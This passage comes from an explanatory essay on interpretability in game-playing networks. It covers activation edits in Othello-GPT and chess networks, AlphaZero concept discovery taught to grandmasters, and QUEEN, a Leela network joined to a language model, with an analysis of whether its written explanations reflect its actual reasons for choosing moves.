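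A network that predicts human moves may score badly in matches because it is imitating bad players, even though it could produce better moves. But the edit may change more than the skill estimate. Random opening moves put the network in an unfamiliar state, and part of the gain from the edit might come from pushing the network back towards the states of normal games.

### One board or many local rules

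In 2024, a group including Karvonen argued in a post on the forum LessWrong that Othello-GPT had learned a "bag of heuristics". In their view, it predicts legal moves with many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board, rather than with a compact general method. Jenner and colleagues say this might be expected in any network with a similar design, because such networks tend to add up the results of many short calculations, which suits a large collection of simple rules.

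*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) fits a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to each neuron's activity. About half of the neurons in one layer follow such a tree closely. Some respond when a move becomes legal along a particular diagonal. Switching off the neurons that respond to one pattern harms the network's predictions for that pattern much more than for others.

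Those results are convincing evidence of local rules, but the rules may still depend on a shared representation of the board. The same paper describes Othello-GPT as updating this representation and then using it to predict legal moves. The edits also support this, because if each rule depended on its own familiar sequence of moves, changing one tile in the activations would not produce the right legal moves on an impossible board. Yuan and Søgaard report that their Othello models learned very similar board features, although this similarity can't show how the models use them.

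Local rules can also be completely reliable in a game as small as Othello. A separate rule can cover each combination of empty tile, direction and number of trapped discs. The standard board needs only 960 of these rules, and Othello-GPT has about 16,000 neurons. A network with all 960 rules and an accurate representation of the board would never make an illegal move. Similarly, ordinary chess programs often store a list of the squares a knight can reach from each of the 64 squares.

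Keeping the board accurate is harder, because a single move can flip discs in several directions. If the rules for updating the board are only usually right, the stored board may diverge from the real one in unusual games. That could be why the championship network made so many illegal moves in Vafa and colleagues' games with random replacements.

The difference matters for claims about how general a network's understanding is, but not for claims about competence or use, since a collection of local rules can produce legal moves and rely on a stored board. On a board with a ninth column, the 960 local rules would not cover the new tiles, much like the eight rules for the king-and-pawn ending. Othello-GPT could not take that test without further training because it has no way to name a tile in a ninth column. A chess network that reads the board directly would be easier to test with altered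 rules.

### When an edit misleads

McGrath and colleagues warn that an edit can push a network into a state it never reaches by itself, and this applies to all these experiments. Patching reduces the risk because the copied activations come from a real position, but no real position may produce them together with the activations left unchanged. If the activations on h4 come from a position where the rook is blocked and all the others come from one where it isn't, the network is working with contradictory information. Its top move could then become less likely only because the edit has disrupted its calculations.

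The best way to guard against mistaking general disruption for a specific effect is to compare the edit with equally large edits elsewhere. Jenner and colleagues had several such comparisons, including the other squares and the heads for other pieces, which general disruption should also have affected. The Othello edits have a different safeguard, because damage might make a network's predictions worse but is very unlikely to produce exactly the legal moves of the edited board.

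Edits that push activations in one direction, as in the experiments on safety and skill, need more caution. A strong enough push can change a network's moves through a mechanism that it hardly uses in normal play. If an edit is meant to make the network treat White's knight as missing, researchers can compare the edited activations with those the network produces when the knight really is missing. If the two differ greatly, the edit may have worked through such a mechanism. Researchers can't make this comparison for an Othello board that no game can reach, because there is no list of moves to give the network.

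An edit that has no effect is not conclusive either, because a network may store the same information in two places, so removing one copy changes nothing. To show that a network doesn't use its record of the opponent's replies, for example, researchers would have to remove every copy, and they can't be sure they have found them all.

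## Teaching people and explaining moves

Besides probing and editing a network, researchers can find out what it knows by trying to pass its knowledge on to people. They have chosen examples that might teach strong players an idea, and they have trained a network to explain its moves in words.

### Concepts without names

McGrath and colleagues' probes could find only concepts that people had already named, but a program that plays better than any human may also rely on unnamed ones. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues proposed a way to find these concepts and teach them to grandmasters. They published the study in a journal in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

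The researchers compare the line that AlphaZero's search chose with another that the search rated clearly worse. They record one layer's activations at each step t of both lines, z⁺ for the chosen line and z⁻ for the rejected one. A concept is then a list of weights v, one for each activation, such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here v · z is a weighted sum of the activations, as in a linear probe. Among all the lists that satisfy the inequalities, the method picks the one whose weights have the smallest total size, ignoring their signs. This pushes most of the weights to zero. (If AlphaZero chose its line in order to prevent something, the inequality points the other way.)

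Suppose a layer has only two activations. They are (3, 1) and then (4, 2) in the chosen line, and (1, 1) and then (1, 3) in the rejected one. Weights of zero would satisfy the inequality as written, so we require the chosen line to score at least 1 more at each step. The smallest weights that achieve this are 0.5 and 0, which put the chosen line ahead by 1 and then by 1.5 and ignore the second activation.

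Finding such weights proves little by itself. One of the two layers that Schut and colleagues used has 16,384 activations, and a single search produces far fewer inequalities, so some list of weights will nearly always satisfy them. Many of these lists will describe only one position, so the researchers filtered them.

The researchers first checked whether another network could learn each concept from examples. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it to copy the finished program's policy in some of these positions and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less, even when the test positions were random too. The concept positions therefore seem to be good training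 material in general, which makes it harder to say that a student who improves has learned one particular idea.

The other filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues took typical patterns of activation from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, then tried to rebuild each concept's list of weights from a limited number of patterns from one set or the other. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, and fewer than 2% of all candidates passed both filters. "Novel" therefore means that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones when both are represented by AlphaZero's own network. A plan that every grandmaster knows but rarely gets to play might also pass.

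### Four grandmasters

All four grandmasters were current or former holders of world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, nearly always with four puzzles per concept. They first solved the puzzles without help, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculated continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned the puzzles to the first or last phase and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

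| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper gives the last two changes as 16 and 6 points. It seems to have rounded one down and overlooked the missing puzzle in the other.)

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, which provokes Black to push a pawn to h6, and only then retreats to e3. White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, and stands better because the pawn move has exposed Black's king; without it, White would be lost. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero prepares to advance a pawn in front of its own king, which players usually avoid. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none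 of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

Together the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. If the puzzles were independent and equally hard, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 50. But the first grandmaster accounts for five of the 11 extra correct answers. The other players' combined score rose from 33% to 49%, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in seven.

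The published error estimate makes the result look more certain than it is. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did the same as before on three and got worse on two, which gives a standard error of at least 0.3 even if the gains were spread as evenly as possible.

A larger problem is that the study describes no control group. Players who have just seen a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions may start looking for quiet, odd-looking moves everywhere, and do better on the next set without having learned any specific concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but they think such experienced players are less susceptible because they look for unobvious moves anyway. They call the study a proof of concept. The experiment with student networks did have a comparison group, which was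 trained on random positions. The equivalent for people would be a group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before taking the same final test.

Even with a control group, the scores would mainly be evidence about the puzzles and the players. If the grandmasters did learn something specific, positions grouped by AlphaZero's activations share something that people can learn. Only an intervention could show whether AlphaZero uses the same weights to choose its moves.

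### Two bishops against a knight

People had tried to learn from a perfect player long before. In 1983 Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, generated a tablebase for the ending of two bishops against a knight. Since 1851, players had relied on a set-up of king and knight near a corner that was thought to draw. The tablebase showed that the bishops generally win, but can need up to 66 moves, more than the 50-move rule normally allows.

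John Roycroft, a British specialist in composed endgames, studied this ending with the table's help during the 1980s. He could look up the winning moves in the table, but not the purpose of a bishop move in the middle of a 60-move win. Nobody seems to have reduced the method to anything as short as the rule of the opposition.

Donald Michie, a pioneer of artificial intelligence in Britain, and Danny Kopec, who helped compile the suite of 24 test positions, described the general problem as a mismatch between machine representations and human concepts. People cannot memorize a whole table or do all the calculation in a deep search, so they may be unable to follow or check either one, even when it is entirely correct.

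Other tables were more instructive. In three books published between 1992 and 1995, the grandmaster John Nunn used Thompson's tables to analyse more than 20 types of ending. He had to find the ideas behind the tables' facts himself, and he explained much of what he found in terms that players could use.

The grandmasters in the AlphaZero study had an easier task than Roycroft. They had to find one move per puzzle, whereas a player with the two bishops has to find dozens in a row, and one mistake can undo all the progress. Their positions were also selected to share an idea, and would do so if the method worked. But like Roycroft, they still had to work out the idea. Schut and colleagues describe only loosely what the two puzzles with the bishop and the pawn advance have in common, and admit that it is not clear what makes them a single concept.

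A teacher that could answer questions might help. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, imagine a version of AlphaZero built on a language model. It would find out what a player already understands, set puzzles slightly beyond that, and introduce a new word, such as "super_chess_37", for an idea that has no human name. They accept that teaching by conversation may leave out important parts of what a model does and depends on the model cooperating. This kind of teaching would also require one system to be good at both chess and language.

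### Connecting Leela to a language model

QUEEN, a Princeton model from October 2026, is an attempt to build such a system. Its chess knowledge comes from a Leela network with 240 million parameters, and its language from SmolLM3, a small general-purpose model with three billion. Bhaskar and colleagues inserted 16 trainable blocks into the language model so that it can read the activations of Leela's layers while it writes. Leela's weights stay frozen.

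The language model first had to learn to read these activations. It practised on questions whose answers a program could verify, such as which pieces are on the g-file or which can give check. Later questions were of the same kind, but about the position after up to eight further moves. On new positions, the model correctly answered 99.97% of the questions about where the pieces stand and 96.07% of the hardest type, about possible moves in a future position.

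GPT-5.6-Sol then wrote sample analyses of 15,000 positions. Bhaskar and colleagues trained the model on the 8,602 that recommended a legal and reasonably good move. After this training, the model had a rating of 1782.

The model then went through seven rounds of further training. In each round, it analysed a position and named three promising moves, then analysed the positions they led to. If it evaluated these at −2.25, +1.03 and +2.68 pawns for the opponent, for example, the software marked the move leading to the first as the best, because that position was the worst for the opponent. A second language model, Qwen3.8-27B, merged the three analyses into one for the original position. It was instructed not to add chess ideas of its own or overrule the marked move. The first model then trained on the merged analyses, and so learned to write in one attempt the kind of analysis that had previously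 taken several.

This amounts to minimax in words, one move deep. But Stockfish supplies a better move when all three candidates are poor, screens out merged analyses whose main line doesn't improve on the model's first attempt, and fills in the final evaluation, so the gains don't come from the model alone.

After the seventh round, QUEEN was rated 2697, just below the median grandmaster. The 95% margin of error is about ±160 points if none of the 32 games were drawn, so an earlier fall from 2539 to 2434 may have been chance. The Leela network on its own is still rated higher. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of putting the network's knowledge into words.

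### Training without Leela

To see how much Leela contributes, Bhaskar and colleagues trained a version without it on the same practice questions, giving it a written list of the pieces and their squares instead. Another version had Leela but was not trained on the practice questions. The last column below gives the share of 1,000 tactical puzzles in which the first move was not a mistake, meaning that Stockfish estimated it lowered the winning chances by less than ten percentage points.

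| Version, after training on the sample analyses | Rating | Acceptable first moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 1782 | 73.9% |
| Written list of pieces instead of Leela | 514 | 9.7% |
| Leela, but no practice questions | 514 | 1.3% |

The researchers assign a rating of 514 to any player that loses every game, as they did with C1-4B, so the 1,268-point drop does not measure the effect of removing Leela. Both reduced versions have this rating, but they could still differ greatly in strength, and their puzzle scores suggest that there is some difference.

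Bhaskar and colleagues also made this comparison before the seven rounds that turned the early model into QUEEN, and went no further because each round requires a lot of expensive data. The complete version gained 915 points in those rounds, and nobody knows how much the others would have gained. The result does show that both Leela and the practice questions matter for a good start. The version without practice questions had access to all of Leela's activations and still played terribly, so access to information is not enough if a model has not learned to read it.

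### Good moves with bad reasons

Bhaskar and colleagues judged QUEEN's explanations partly by using Stockfish to check for mistakes in the line of play each one gives to support its move. GPT-5.6-Sol then gave each explanation two scores from 1 to 5, a structural score for the moves and variations discussed and a conceptual score for using chess ideas correctly, such as calling something a fork only if it attacks two pieces.

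| Model | First move acceptable | Whole line free of mistakes | Structural | Conceptual | Fluency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QUEEN | 91.6% | 68.8% | 3.51 | 2.76 | 4.45 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 82.5% | 66.9% | 3.55 | 3.30 | 4.98 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.9% | 65.1% | 3.51 | 3.61 | 4.99 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 53.5% | 35.6% | 2.82 | 2.94 | 4.96 |
| C1-4B | 43.2% | not tested | 2.48 | 2.16 | 4.94 |

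(The percentages are for the 1,000 tactical puzzles. On ordinary positions from human games, the first three models rank in the same order on both measures.)

QUEEN scores best on both measures of its moves, but most of its lead comes from the first move. When its first move was acceptable, the whole line was free of mistakes 75% of the time, compared with 79% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 81% for Gemini. QUEEN's rate may be lower partly because it finds acceptable first moves in harder puzzles, where the other models get the first move wrong. Still, in more than a fifth of the puzzles, QUEEN recommends an acceptable move but supports it with a line that contains a mistake.

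QUEEN's use of chess ideas is weaker still, and it scores below even GPT-5.6-Luna, which plays much worse chess than QUEEN does. One of its published analyses includes the claim that Black "possesses the bishop pair", although White also has two bishops. It also describes a black knight on f8 as on its starting square, but Black's knights start on b8 and g8. The recommended move, queen to c2, doesn't depend on either claim.

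Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that false claims about chess ideas survive from round to round when Qwen merges the analyses. This fits the way the training works, since Stockfish can reject a bad move or line, but nothing in the loop checks whether a move described as a fork really is one. The rounds therefore improve the moves but leave the use of chess terms about as reliable as before.

The judge, GPT-5.6-Sol, rated its own explanations alongside its competitors' and gave itself the highest conceptual score. It rated Gemini slightly higher for structure, so it did not favour itself on every criterion. It could check the variations against Stockfish's main lines, but it had no equivalent reference for the ideas. The gap between 2.76 and 3.61 would be easier to trust if strong human players had rated the explanations without knowing which model wrote each one.

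### Stated reasons and actual reasons

A program can give a correct reason for a move even if that reason didn't lead to the move. For example, it may explain that it advanced the a-pawn because the black king is too far away to catch it. That can be true of the position even if the program chose the move only because it resembles others that worked in similar positions. A student can learn just as much from the explanation either way, but someone who uses it to predict what the program will do when the king is closer may be badly wrong.

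To test whether QUEEN simply copied Leela's preferred move and added a justification, Bhaskar and colleagues took 1,000 positions in which at least five moves were almost as good as the best. QUEEN chose a different move from Leela in 53.8% of them, and in 14.7% its move was outside Leela's top five.

That is evidence against exact copying. However, a small disturbance is enough to change the choice in these positions, so an imperfect copy's moves would often differ from Leela's too. The result also does not show that QUEEN's words influenced its move. QUEEN could have its own way of ranking moves, choose one, and then write a justification for it.

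The training examples were made in roughly that way. Simple arithmetic picked the best move before Qwen wrote the merged analysis, and Qwen had instructions to keep that move even if the text seemed to favour another. QUEEN's published analysis of the position with the knight on f8 follows the same order. It makes general remarks for one paragraph, names queen to c2 as the best move, and then discusses what is wrong with the alternatives. A language model writes from beginning to end, so QUEEN's written objections to the other moves could not have influenced its choice. It may have worked out similar objections internally before writing them down, but the text can't show that.

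Another experiment separates the reasons from the choice even more clearly. Bhaskar and colleagues replaced GPT-5.6-Sol's sample analyses with ones that a program wrote from templates. Stockfish's neural network scored the positions in the program's search, while the sentences described changes in the older, hand-written features, such as mobility and king safety. The model trained on these examples started with a rating of 2115, higher than the 1782 of the ordinary version, and was still ahead three rounds later, at 2497 to 2346. So a model can become strong by training on explanations that were never an account of how anyone chose the moves. (The researchers take this as a sign that the model can learn to give high-quality explanations without a frontier model's help, but the comparison they report is of playing strength.)

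Testers could check more directly whether what QUEEN writes affects the move it recommends. They could ask for a move without letting it write an analysis first. If it nearly always chose the same move as it did with an analysis, the analysis would have little effect on its choice. They could also let it write half an analysis, insert a false statement, such as that the queen on c2 can be captured, and see whether its recommendation changed. To test a particular reason, they could alter the board so that the reason no longer held. If QUEEN recommended the pawn advance just as confidently with the black king next to the pawn, the king's distance was probably not its reason.

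### Whether understanding requires explanation

People might fail these tests too. The strong player who could not tell Meyer-Kahlen what was wrong with a move is an example of someone who could judge a move without explaining it. If masters find good moves largely by recognising familiar patterns, as Chase and Simon's work suggests, the reasons they give afterwards may also be reconstructions. Skill and explanation do go together to some extent. Skilled game players who think aloud mention general principles more often than weaker ones, but that doesn't show that they used those principles to choose their moves.

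The AlphaZero study is a problem for the view that understanding requires being able to explain. If the grandmaster who went from none to two out of four really did learn the concept, the player did so before anyone had put it into words, and even the researchers could describe it only loosely. It would be odd to say that the player understood nothing new until someone named it. On the other hand, by GPT-5.6-Sol's own rating, its explanations use chess ideas more accurately than QUEEN's, yet it would be expected to lose nearly every game against QUEEN.

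A player who can't explain an idea can still show that they understand when it applies. A player who understands the queen sacrifice should play it when Black has a pawn on h6, but not when the pawn isn't there. A pair of positions like that would test a grandmaster, AlphaZero or QUEEN equally well.
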